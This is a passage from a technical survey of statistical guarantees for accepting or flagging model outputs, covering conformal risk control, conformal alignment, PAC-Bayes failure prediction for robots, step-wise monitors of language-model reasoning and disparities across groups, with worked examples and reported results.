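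Developers can also choose the threshold on one labelled set and test it once on another, again with the full δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers both this method and the Bonferroni correction for a system that uses the proof checker Lean to judge answers to mathematical problems. Splitting the data uses up labels that could have tightened the bound, and the two sets must stay separate. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, uses a fixed list of candidate thresholds that come from neither the held-out set nor the test set. It selects the certified rule that accepts the most held-out images.

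### Why the source of the score does not matter

None of these arguments depends on any property of the score. Once the threshold is fixed, the score only determines which answers the system accepts, and the binomial bound applies to the errors among those answers. The same guarantee can apply to a softmax probability, a percentage stated in words, a monitor's output or even a random number, provided that nobody changes the score after seeing the held-out labels.

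A monitor therefore has no advantage in validity over the base model's own confidence. Even with an uninformative score, the probability of a false certificate is at most δ, but usually no threshold that accepts answers is certified.

In the two-group example, the target error rate is 2%, with 1,000 held-out answers and δ = 5%. A threshold on the base model's confidence can only accept every answer or none. Accepting every answer would require at most 12 errors among the 1,000, but there are about 100, so the system has to withhold them all.

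The monitor accepts the 500 easy answers, all of which are correct. With a single threshold chosen in advance, the upper bound on the error rate of accepted answers is the 0.6% calculated earlier, well within the target. Both systems have a valid guarantee, but only the one with the monitor answers any questions.

*Learn then Test* also includes an example with a separate monitor. One model predicts a household's medical spending, and a second predicts the size of the first model's error. The system withholds a prediction when the predicted error is large, and uses held-out data to certify a limit on the mean squared error of the remaining predictions. The testing procedure would be the same if any other score replaced the second model's output.

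Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the score directly in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* by applying one selection procedure, whose guarantee holds on average, to three scores from the same ImageNet classifier. Two of these scores are the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the DOCTOR score, which is based on the sum of the squared class probabilities.

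| Score | Error rate, 5% target | Correct answers accepted, 5% target | Error rate, 10% target | Correct answers accepted, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 4.97% | 63.9% | 9.97% | 80.0% |
| Energy | 4.86% | 11.8% | 9.94% | 50.6% |
| DOCTOR | 4.95% | 63.8% | 9.92% | 79.7% |

All three scores met the targets on average, but at the 5% target, the energy score accepted less than a fifth as many correct answers as the others. Huang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the best possible score for their procedure is the true probability that the answer is wrong. That probability ranks answers in the same order as Chow's rule, so anything that helps a monitor rank errors better can also increase the coverage a guarantee allows.

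### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives an average guarantee instead of a high-probability one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss L_i(λ) for each held-out example i at threshold λ. The loss is at most B and must never increase as the threshold gets stricter. Their rule chooses the laxest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

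The extra B is the worst possible loss for the next, unseen example. If the held-out examples and the next one are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next example is at most α.

The proof compares the actual rule with a second rule that uses all n + 1 losses, including the unseen one, and picks the laxest threshold at which their average is at most α. Because the examples are exchangeable, the next example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss under the second rule is their average, which is at most α. The actual rule overstates the unseen loss, which makes it at least as strict as the second rule, so its expected loss is also at most α.

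A natural loss for error detection is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can change a 1 to a 0 but not the reverse. With 1,000 held-out answers and α = 2%, the rule allows up to 19 accepted errors, since (19 + 1)/1,001 is just below 2%. But the 2% limit applies to the share of all inputs on which the system accepts a wrong answer, which equals coverage times selective risk. At 50% coverage, it allows a selective risk of 4%.

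Bounding selective risk itself requires a different loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 0 to an accepted correct answer, 1 to an accepted wrong answer and α to a withheld answer. For a fixed threshold, the expected loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But the original rule requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss, and withholding a correct answer raises it from 0 to α. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already shown that without this requirement, the rule can have an expected loss close to the maximum.

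No rule can avoid this problem completely. Suppose that every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of its score, and that the target is 2%. Whatever threshold the rule picks, 10% of the answers it accepts will be wrong in the long run, so it can keep the average error rate among accepted answers within 2% only by accepting nothing. *LEC* (2025) presents an average guarantee of this kind for selective prediction, assuming only that the data are exchangeable, but the example shows that no method that sometimes accepts an answer can have this guarantee under that assumption alone. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) guarantees only that the error rate meets the target in the limit of a very large held-out set, and only if the chance of accepting an answer does not shrink to zero.

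A high-probability guarantee can cope with the same example because it allows a bad threshold to pass for a share δ of held-out sets. Angelopoulos's solution is to add a term to the bound. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking by which the chosen threshold moves when one example is removed. The expected loss is then at most α + β, where

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

Dividing β by the coverage c converts this into a bound on selective risk, α + β/c. The paper's corollary omits this division. In the example where every answer has a 10% chance of error, β shrinks towards zero as the held-out set grows while the error rate stays at 10%, so the corollary is false as printed.

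K tends to be small when the score ranks answers well, because the error rate among accepted answers then crosses the target at a clear point. Here a better score improves the bound as well as the coverage. Angelopoulos suggests estimating E[K] by repeatedly resampling the data, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Conformal alignment

A developer often has a batch of answers to check at once. For this situation, *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) combines a trained monitor with a limit on the false discovery rate. This rate is the share of unacceptable answers among those the system accepts from a batch, averaged over batches and held-out sets. A batch with no accepted answers counts as zero.

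Their method splits the labelled answers into two parts. One part trains the monitor to predict whether an answer is acceptable. The other part, with n answers, provides a p-value for each new answer j:

p_j = (1 + number of unacceptable held-out answers that score at least as well as j) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few known bad answers scored as well as the new answer. The method then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of handling many tests at once. It sorts the p-values of the M new answers, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/M, and accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values. If the held-out and new answers are exchangeable, the false discovery rate is at most α.

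Suppose the two-group example has 1,000 held-out answers, 1,000 new ones and a 2% target. No bad answer gets as good a monitor score as an answer to an easy question, so each of the 500 new answers to easy questions has a p-value of 1/1,001, or 0.1%. The limit for the 500th smallest p-value is 1%, so the method accepts all 500. With the base model's own confidence, all 100 held-out errors tie with every new answer, so each p-value is 101/1,001, or 10.1%. The largest limit is 2%, so the method accepts none.

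The false discovery rate is easier to control than the average error rate among accepted answers because it counts batches with no accepted answers as having zero error. If every answer had a 10% chance of error, a method could meet a 2% target by accepting answers from at most one batch in five. The accepted answers would still be wrong 10% of the time. The two measures are usually close for large batches and held-out sets, but the difference may matter to a user who sees only accepted answers.

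Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with two older models, OPT-13B and Llama 2 13B. An answer counted as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the guarantee applied to that measure rather than to truth. The monitor was a logistic regression on the base model's P(True) score and several measures of agreement among 20 sampled answers. Over 500 repetitions, each with a batch of 500 questions, the average error rate stayed within every target from 5% to 95%.

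Coverage depended heavily on the base model. At a 5% target, the method accepted about half of Llama 2's acceptable answers but almost none of OPT's. About half of all OPT's answers were unacceptable.

They also tried accepting an answer whenever its P(True) score was at least 1 − α, as if the score were a true probability. This rule exceeded the target error rate and still accepted fewer acceptable answers than their method, so raw confidence is unreliable. Confidence can still have a guarantee, however. When they trained the predictor on P(True) alone and used the same p-values and selection procedure, the error rate stayed within the target. P(True) was one of the least useful features, while some measures of agreement between sampled answers were among the best. Those measures also come from the base model, so much of the monitor's advantage came from using better signals of the model's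 own uncertainty.

The second experiment used chest X-ray reports written by a fine-tuned model. A report was acceptable if at least 12 of 14 findings matched those in a radiologist's report, according to an automatic labelling tool. The error rate again stayed within the target, but the method accepted a smaller share of the acceptable outputs than in the question-answering tests. About 500 labelled reports, including those used to train the monitor, were enough for useful results.

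### Certified coverage for language models

Huang and colleagues use a similar method without training a monitor. They describe a correction to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that lets it accept more answers when the base model is accurate. Multiplying out their formula gives the same selection rule as conformal alignment, except for how it breaks ties. The practical difference is that their score can be the model's own confidence, so all the labelled data can be used to set the threshold.

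The table shows how many answers this allowed the system to accept on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option, 1,000 held-out questions and a 10% target error rate. MedMCQA is a set of medical exam questions. Each cell gives the error rate when the system accepts every answer, then the certified coverage.

| Base model | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4%, 21.1% | 35.9%, 40.7% |
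| Qwen3 32B | 33.4%, 38.3% | 21.4%, 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.9%, 55.2% | 18.2%, 80.1% |

The average error rate among accepted answers was between 9.9% and 10.0% in every case, but the guarantee applies only to the average, so single runs can exceed the target. Many applications could use these coverage guarantees, which come from the base model's own confidence without a monitor.

A better score can greatly raise coverage. On difficult mathematics problems with a target error rate of 2.5%, Huang and colleagues accepted 27.2% of the correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when they used a score based on token probabilities, and 95.4% when they used a score based on agreement among several sampled answers. Part of this gain came from better answers, because the second method also replaced the single answer with the majority answer, which cut the base error rate from 8.9%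 to 6.2%.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores from the same model: the average likelihood of the answer's tokens and the model's judgement when asked to check its answer. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, checking raised coverage (the share of answers accepted) from 0.9% to 46.3% at a 10% error rate. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, checking had an error rate of 39.5% at 80% coverage, compared with 37.5% for the total likelihood of the answer. These are measured error rates without a certified bound. If a system accepted 463 of 1,000 held-out answers at one fixed threshold, certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence would require no more than 35 errors among the 463, an observed rate of 7.6%.

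Trained monitors do not always provide more coverage than the base model's own scores. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares trained probes with two scores that need no training: the likelihood of the whole answer, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, using the better of two probes. Each number is the excess area under the curve of error rate against coverage, which is zero for a perfect ranking.

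| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.194 | 0.244 | 0.225 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.045 | 0.163 | 0.210 |
| Trained probe | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| Probe and semantic entropy combined | 0.055 | 0.184 | 0.236 |

The probe ranked answers better than likelihood on two of the three datasets, but semantic entropy did better than the probe on all three, and combining them did not help. But semantic entropy requires sampling several answers to each question, so the probe may still be worth using where computation is limited. The study did not certify any of these results.

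How well a model's own confidence identifies correct answers also varies widely among larger models. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* found that the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% it was most confident about. For GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy hardly changed, so a threshold on that model's confidence would reduce coverage without making accepted answers much more reliable.

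Certifying even the best of these results would take a lot of labelled data. If Sonnet also had a 1.3% error rate at 30% coverage on a held-out set, certifying an error rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence would require about 1,150 accepted answers, and so nearly 4,000 labelled questions. A monitor with the same error rate at 60% coverage would need about half as many labelled questions.

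## Guarantees on missed errors and false alarms

A system with an accurate base model can meet a bound on selective risk by accepting every answer, so the bound does not ensure that a monitor catches any errors. Someone who relies on the monitor to catch errors needs a bound on its miss rate, and someone who pays for every review needs a bound on its false alarm rate.

### Why a low misclassification rate can mislead

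One way to judge a monitor is by its misclassification rate, the fraction of answers on which it either misses an error or flags a correct answer. With base error rate e, miss rate m and false alarm rate a, this is e·m + (1 − e)·a. When e is small, the miss rate hardly affects it.

In the two-group example, a monitor that flags nothing misclassifies only the 100 errors, a rate of 10%. The monitor that flags every hard question catches all the errors but also flags 400 correct answers, so its rate is 40%. The first monitor therefore has the lower misclassification rate, even though it catches no errors.

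A failure predictor trained to minimize misclassification can miss every failure, however much data it is trained on. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) show this with a toy problem in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. A robot observes a number o, and a disturbance u that it cannot observe also affects the outcome. Both are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if o + u is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. The chance of failure is o/2 when o is positive and zero otherwise, so it never exceeds one half. The predictor with the lowest misclassification rate therefore always predicts success, and it is wrong only 12.5% of the time.

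The observation still contains useful information, as other rules for the same problem show:

| Rule | Misclassification rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Flag if o is above 0.5 | 18.8% | 25% | 17.9% |
| Flag if o is above 0 | 37.5% | 0% | 42.9% |

Farid and colleagues therefore replace the misclassification rate with a weighted sum of the missed-error and false-alarm rates, (1 − λ)·m + λ·a, where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the best monitor flags an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the base model's average error rate, rather than one half. In the two-group example, this monitor flags answers to the hard questions, because their 20% error rate is above the 10% average.

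Calibrated scores don't control these rates either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 99% of tasks have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 1% have a 50% chance, and each task's score equals its chance of success. Flagging every task with a score of at most 1% gives a false alarm rate of about 50%, even though each flagged task has only a 0.5% chance of success. This is because only about 1% of all tasks succeed, and about half of those have the low score.

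### Certifying a monitor on the data that trained it

Farid and colleagues propose a method for robots. The base model is a control policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. The method treats the policy as a black box, so it requires only running the policy and recording whether it fails. At every step, the monitor uses the most recent images to predict failure or success. It catches a failure if it predicts failure at least once before the failure happens, and it raises a false alarm if it predicts failure at any point in a successful run.

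Successive images from one run resemble each other, so they are not independent. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, warn that such sequences violate the exchangeability that conformal guarantees require. Farid and colleagues avoid the problem by counting each run as a single data point. Each run takes place in an independently drawn environment, and the monitor is either right or wrong about the run as a whole.

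Unlike a held-out test, PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow the same runs to train and certify a monitor, at a price that depends on how much the training changed it. The method works with probability distributions over monitors instead of a single monitor. The developer chooses a prior distribution P without looking at the N certification runs, then uses those runs to train a posterior distribution Q. In this case both are normal distributions over the weights of a neural network. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

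true error of Q ≤ observed error of Q + R, where R = √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

Both errors are misclassification rates averaged over monitors drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as Q moves away from P.

The KL term extends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability δ equally among a finite list of monitors. A developer could instead give each monitor f its own share P(f) of δ. The bound for f would then contain ln(1/P(f)), which equals KL(Q‖P) when Q puts all its weight on f.

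With 10,000 runs and δ = 1%, R is 2.2 percentage points if Q equals P, 3.2 points at a KL divergence of 10 and 7.4 points at 100. To reduce the divergence, Farid and colleagues first train the prior on separate runs. They then train the posterior to minimise the bound itself, which is valid because the bound holds for every Q at once.

### Bounding the two rates separately

The miss rate is the share of all runs that end in an undetected failure, divided by the share that end in failure. The second share is unknown, so Farid and colleagues compute lower bounds p₀ and p₁ on the shares of successes and failures. With high probability,

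(1 − λ)·m + λ·a ≤ observed value + (5/3)·√((1 − p)·ln(2/δ) / (N·p)) + C·R,

where p is the smaller of p₀ and p₁, and C = λ/p₀ + (1 − λ)/p₁. Setting λ = 0 bounds the miss rate, and λ = 1 bounds the false alarm rate. (The proof assumes that the observed value is at most one half.)

A fixed number of examples of the rarer outcome is not enough to keep this bound's last term small, although Farid and colleagues say the bound requires nothing more. For the miss rate, that term equals R/p₁. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, it is at least 2.2 percentage points divided by 0.01, or 220 points, so the bound is useless despite 100 recorded failures.

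Applying the first bound to only the failed runs solves this. Given that there are k failures, they are independent draws from the distribution of failures, so k can replace N in the bound. With 100 failures, δ = 1% and a KL divergence of zero, the margin is about 19.5 points, regardless of the number of successful runs.

### Drones and robot arms

In the first experiment, the base model used depth images to steer a small drone around obstacles. The standard setting had randomly placed obstacles, and the occluded setting had further obstacles hidden behind the first ones. The monitor received 20 images a second and had to predict a crash at least half a second ahead, because the drone needed that long to stop.

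In the second, a robot arm had to pick up one of three mugs, and a run failed if the arm didn't lift the mug or pressed on it too hard. Three versions of the policy, saved at different stages of training, had different success rates.

| Task | Policy's failure rate | Bound on misclassification | Misclassified in simulation | Misclassified on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
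| Drone, occluded | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are close to the simulated error rates, and all are lower than the error rate of a monitor that always gives the same prediction. But on their own they allow many missed failures. In the standard drone setting, if every misclassified run were a missed failure, a 12.8% bound would allow a miss rate of 51%. For the best arm policy, the miss rate could be 70%. The separate bounds are therefore more informative. They also stayed close to the measured rates when Farid and colleagues varied the weight on missed failures.

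PAC-Bayes may not have been needed. The drone experiments used 10,000 environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to train and certify the posterior. If the second set had been used only for testing, a single monitor with a 12% error rate would have received about the same 12.8% bound, at 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes therefore improved the bound here only if the monitor's error rate was above 12% before the second round of training.

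Farid and colleagues flew the real drone 15 times in each setting. Whenever the monitor stopped a flight, they repeated it without the monitor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The monitors missed none of the 11 failures, 2 in the standard setting and 9 in the occluded one. If both monitors have the same miss rate, that rate could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. The two failures in the standard setting alone give an upper limit of 78%.

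The theorem does not cover these flights, because it concerns new environments from the simulated distribution. Farid and colleagues made the simulation closer to the real flights by using the real drone's recorded movements. The depth images on the real flights were generated from obstacle positions measured by a motion capture system, so the tests did not include the faults of a real depth camera. Each setting also used one selected monitor, while the theorem bounds the average over the posterior.

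The arm failed in 23 of its 90 hardware trials, and the monitors missed two of those failures. If the trials are independent, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 25%. With the middle policy, the misclassification rate was 13.3%, just above the 13.0% bound, but 30 trials are far too few to show that the bound failed.

### Average guarantees from a few known errors

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses simpler mathematics to bound the miss rate of a warning system with very little data. In its simplest form, the method takes the monitor's scores for k held-out errors, where a higher score means an error is more likely. It sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores and flags every new answer that scores at least as high.

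A developer can set the monitor's threshold at the lowest score among k held-out errors. If a new error is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 scores. The monitor misses it only if its score is the lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/(k + 1). Nineteen held-out errors are enough for an average miss rate of at most 5%. With more errors, the developer can raise the threshold to the j-th lowest score, which gives a bound of j/(k + 1).

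The false alarm rate depends on the score. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether a robot's grasp will succeed. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the method missed 5% of failed grasps and flagged 11% of successful ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. In a driving test with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the method warned of vehicles coming too close, with a false alarm rate well below 1%.

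They also proved a limit for rules that use only a new score's rank among the scores of k known errors. If such a rule keeps the miss rate within ε for every possible distribution, it cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 − (k + 1)ε. With nine known errors and a 5% limit on the miss rate, this bound is 50%, even for an excellent score.

Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee suits an individual driver, who is unlikely to face more than one dangerous situation. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry about many failures occurring together. Luo and colleagues were reassured by how little the results varied between repeated trials. But at one setting, with a target miss rate of 6%, the variance was 0.0014. This is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so miss rates of nearly 10% would not be unusual. Some of this variation comes from the small number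 of unsafe examples in each test.

### The same method with a high-probability guarantee

Farid and colleagues object that conformal methods such as this one do not generally give high-probability guarantees. In a simulation of their toy problem, the average miss rate was within the 5% target, but many individual predictors exceeded it. This is a fair criticism of the average guarantee, because when 19 errors set the threshold, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for up to 38% (0.95¹⁹) of held-out sets.

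Farid and colleagues also say that a version of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. A 2012 result in Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* shows that this is wrong for split conformal prediction, which sets its threshold on separate held-out data. The paper by Barber and colleagues that they cite for the difficulty is about a different problem, guarantees for particular inputs or subgroups.

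Vovk's result is easy to derive for the miss rate. Consider the share α of all possible errors that have the lowest scores. If the threshold is the j-th lowest of k held-out scores, the true miss rate can exceed α only if fewer than j held-out errors fall in that share. Therefore

P(true miss rate > α) ≤ P(at most j − 1 heads in k tosses of a coin with bias α).

To meet a chosen δ, the developer picks the largest j for which the right-hand side is at most δ. This takes one binomial calculation and no change to the monitor. With 200 held-out errors, a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the threshold can miss up to four of the errors, compared with nine under the average guarantee.

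The same paper describes a label-conditional version of conformal prediction, which sets thresholds separately for each class. With right and wrong answers as the two classes, it bounds the false alarm rate and the miss rate. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that split conformal prediction is a special case of several newer methods of risk control, some with guarantees that hold on average and others with guarantees that hold with high probability.

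### The cost of certifying rare errors

Luo and colleagues estimate that an average guarantee needs about 1/ε known errors for a limit of ε, while a high-probability guarantee needs a number proportional to 1/ε². The second estimate relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose when the miss rate is close to zero. If a monitor catches every held-out error, the exact binomial bound used for selective risk needs only about ln(1/δ)/ε of them. The table gives the smallest number of held-out errors that can certify each limit, assuming the monitor catches them all.

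| Limit on the miss rate | Average guarantee | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 95% confidence, using Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 135 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 688 | 14,979 |

At 95% confidence, the stronger guarantee needs only about three times as many errors as the average one. The 59 errors are enough either to test a threshold fixed in advance or to set the threshold at their lowest score. Setting it at the lowest score always catches all 59, but a single error with an unusually low score can cause many false alarms.

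Most of the labelling usually goes into finding errors. If the base model is wrong 1% of the time, collecting 59 errors takes about 5,900 labelled answers on average, and at an error rate of 0.1% it takes about 59,000. Certifying a false alarm rate below 5% takes only 59 correct answers, none of them flagged, and these are easy to collect because nearly every labelled answer is correct. The better the base model, the harder it is to certify that a monitor catches its remaining errors. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this limit for policies that succeed 99.9% of the time.

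The miss rate depends only on how the monitor handles the model's errors, so a developer can search for errors deliberately, as Luo and colleagues suggest for unsafe driving situations. But these errors must be representative of those in deployment. Labelling only the answers that the monitor flags would find errors with little effort, but it would leave out every error that the monitor misses.

### Monitors that check a process at every step

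A monitor that watches a language model solve a problem, or an agent carry out a task, can raise an alarm after any step. Checking at every step catches errors earlier but creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs with 20 checks would have at least one false alarm.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use one threshold for the whole run. A separate model, called a verifier, scores the work after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. A run therefore triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold, so the methods for single answers can be applied to that one number. They set the threshold on successful held-out runs to limit false alarms, or on failed ones to limit misses. They give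 both an average and a high-probability version of the guarantees.

The method in *E-valuator* combines the evidence from all the steps so far. After step t, it computes

M_t = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run).

Suppose a step looks bad 60% of the time in failing runs and 20% of the time in successful ones, independently of the other steps. A bad-looking step then multiplies M by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a good-looking one multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however long the game lasts. An alarm that goes off when M reaches 20 is therefore triggered in at most 5% of successful runs. Three bad-looking steps at the start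 trigger it, since 3³ = 27.

This argument requires the true probabilities, which developers have to estimate. Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far, and convert its output into an estimate of M. The estimated M may not behave like a fair game, so Ville's inequality may not apply. They therefore also record the highest M in each of n separate successful runs and use these values to set the threshold. This restores a high-probability guarantee however large the estimation error is. The guarantee requires n to be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α), which again gives 59 runs when α and δ are both 5%.

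They compared several methods on six datasets. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Score and threshold | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, alarm below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from held-out runs | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated M, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
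| Estimated M, threshold from held-out runs | 31% | 78% |

Only the two thresholds from held-out runs kept within the limit, and the one that used M caught more than twice as many failures as the other. Schirmer and colleagues also found that the estimation error can push the false alarm rate above the limit. *E-valuator* with the ordinary Ville threshold exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral 7B, a small and fairly weak model.

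The two papers report opposite results on which method warns earlier. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Sadhuka and colleagues report that at a 30% limit M detected failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. One alternative was a single threshold on the verifier's score, set on held-out data, which is essentially the method Schirmer and colleagues recommend. In Schirmer and colleagues' own tests on MATH, that method warned earlier than M, after about half the steps. The papers used different language models and verifiers, and Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the failures each method caught, which may differ between methods.

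Schirmer and colleagues say they know of no earlier monitor for language models with a guarantee on the miss rate. *E-valuator* bounds false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping its two hypotheses would bound misses instead. The monitor would then have to treat every run as failing until it had enough evidence of success.

When Schirmer and colleagues used failed runs to set the threshold, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but low limits led to many false alarms. The false alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral, which solved 26%. This rate is the share of correct solutions that are flagged, so solving more problems does not by itself raise it. Claude's errors may be harder to recognise, or the smaller number of held-out errors may have led to a more cautious threshold.

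They also compared the verifier with the base model's own confidence, measured by the probability of the least likely token in each step of Mistral's solutions. Monitors using either score can have the same guarantee on false alarms. But with the false alarm rate limited to about 30%, monitors using the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using Mistral's own confidence caught about half. Using the verifier requires running an extra model at every step, whereas using the token probabilities takes almost no extra computation.

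## What the guarantees assume even when the data do not change

### Averages over groups

In the two-group example, accepting every answer meets a 10% limit on selective risk, although 20% of the answers to hard questions are wrong.

Withholding doubtful answers can widen such gaps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading feature often accompanies the label. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lung already have a chest tube. A model can learn to rely on the tube and then miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. On all five datasets, raising the confidence threshold improved the overall accuracy of accepted answers. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only half of all answers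 raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, a set of photographs classified by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell.

The explanation lies in what Jones and colleagues call the margin, which is the confidence of a right answer and minus the confidence of a wrong one. A threshold τ accepts right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of at most −τ. Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 then has these effects:

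| Group's average margin | Accuracy, accepting everything | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, the model is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers, so a stricter threshold makes the accepted answers less accurate. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions with a suitable shape, accuracy steadily rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and steadily falls if it starts below. They addressed this by training the base model to be about equally accurate in every group, after which withholding answers helped all of them. That requires group labels during training and a new base model. If the base model must stay fixed, a monitor could still learn to recognise the group in which higher confidence means an answer is more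 likely to be wrong.

### Single inputs and named groups

A guarantee for every input would rule out hidden groups. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed how little information such a guarantee can give about whether answers are right. Suppose a method gives each input an interval for the chance that the base model's answer is wrong. The intervals must contain the true chance 95% of the time, averaged over new inputs, whatever the distribution. If every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and no input occurs twice, Barber's formula gives an average interval length of at least 75 percentage points, however large the held-out set.

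This happens because the data would look the same if a tenth of the inputs, scattered without any pattern, were certain to produce errors and the rest were certain not to. To be valid in that case too, the intervals must include 0% at least 94% of the time and 100% at least half the time. The average error rate over all inputs, by contrast, is easy to estimate from a thousand examples.

The usual compromise is a guarantee for groups named in advance. (Multicalibration is a similar requirement for scores.) With K groups, a developer can apply the Bonferroni correction and certify a threshold for each group with failure probability δ/K. The main drawback is that this takes more labels. Certifying a 10% limit on the error rate at 95% confidence takes at least 29 labeled accepted answers, all correct. With 100 non-overlapping groups, each group needs at least 73, or 7,300 in total.

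In the two-group example, a developer who knows which questions are hard can set a separate threshold for each group. With a 10% limit for each group, the system accepts the 500 easy answers and withholds the 500 hard ones, just as it does with the monitor. The group label supplies information that the base model's confidence does not contain.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions on ARC-Challenge, with a 10% limit. Replacing a single threshold with separate ones reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3 4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also reduced how often the worst-affected group exceeded the limit, from at least 70% of trials to 1.0% for Qwen and 2.2% for Llama. But a stricter single threshold with the same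 coverage did as well, at 1.0% and 2.0%, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. Separate thresholds had the advantage of finding a safe coverage automatically.

The method's proof has a gap because it corrects for the number of groups but not for the number of thresholds. In each group, out of 100 candidate thresholds, the method keeps the laxest one that passes its test. Fixing the thresholds in advance and dividing δ among them as well as among the groups would close the gap.

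Bounds on selective risk also do not account for how many answers each group receives. A system that withholds every answer from a group has no accepted errors in that group, so Salem and colleagues advise monitoring coverage by group.
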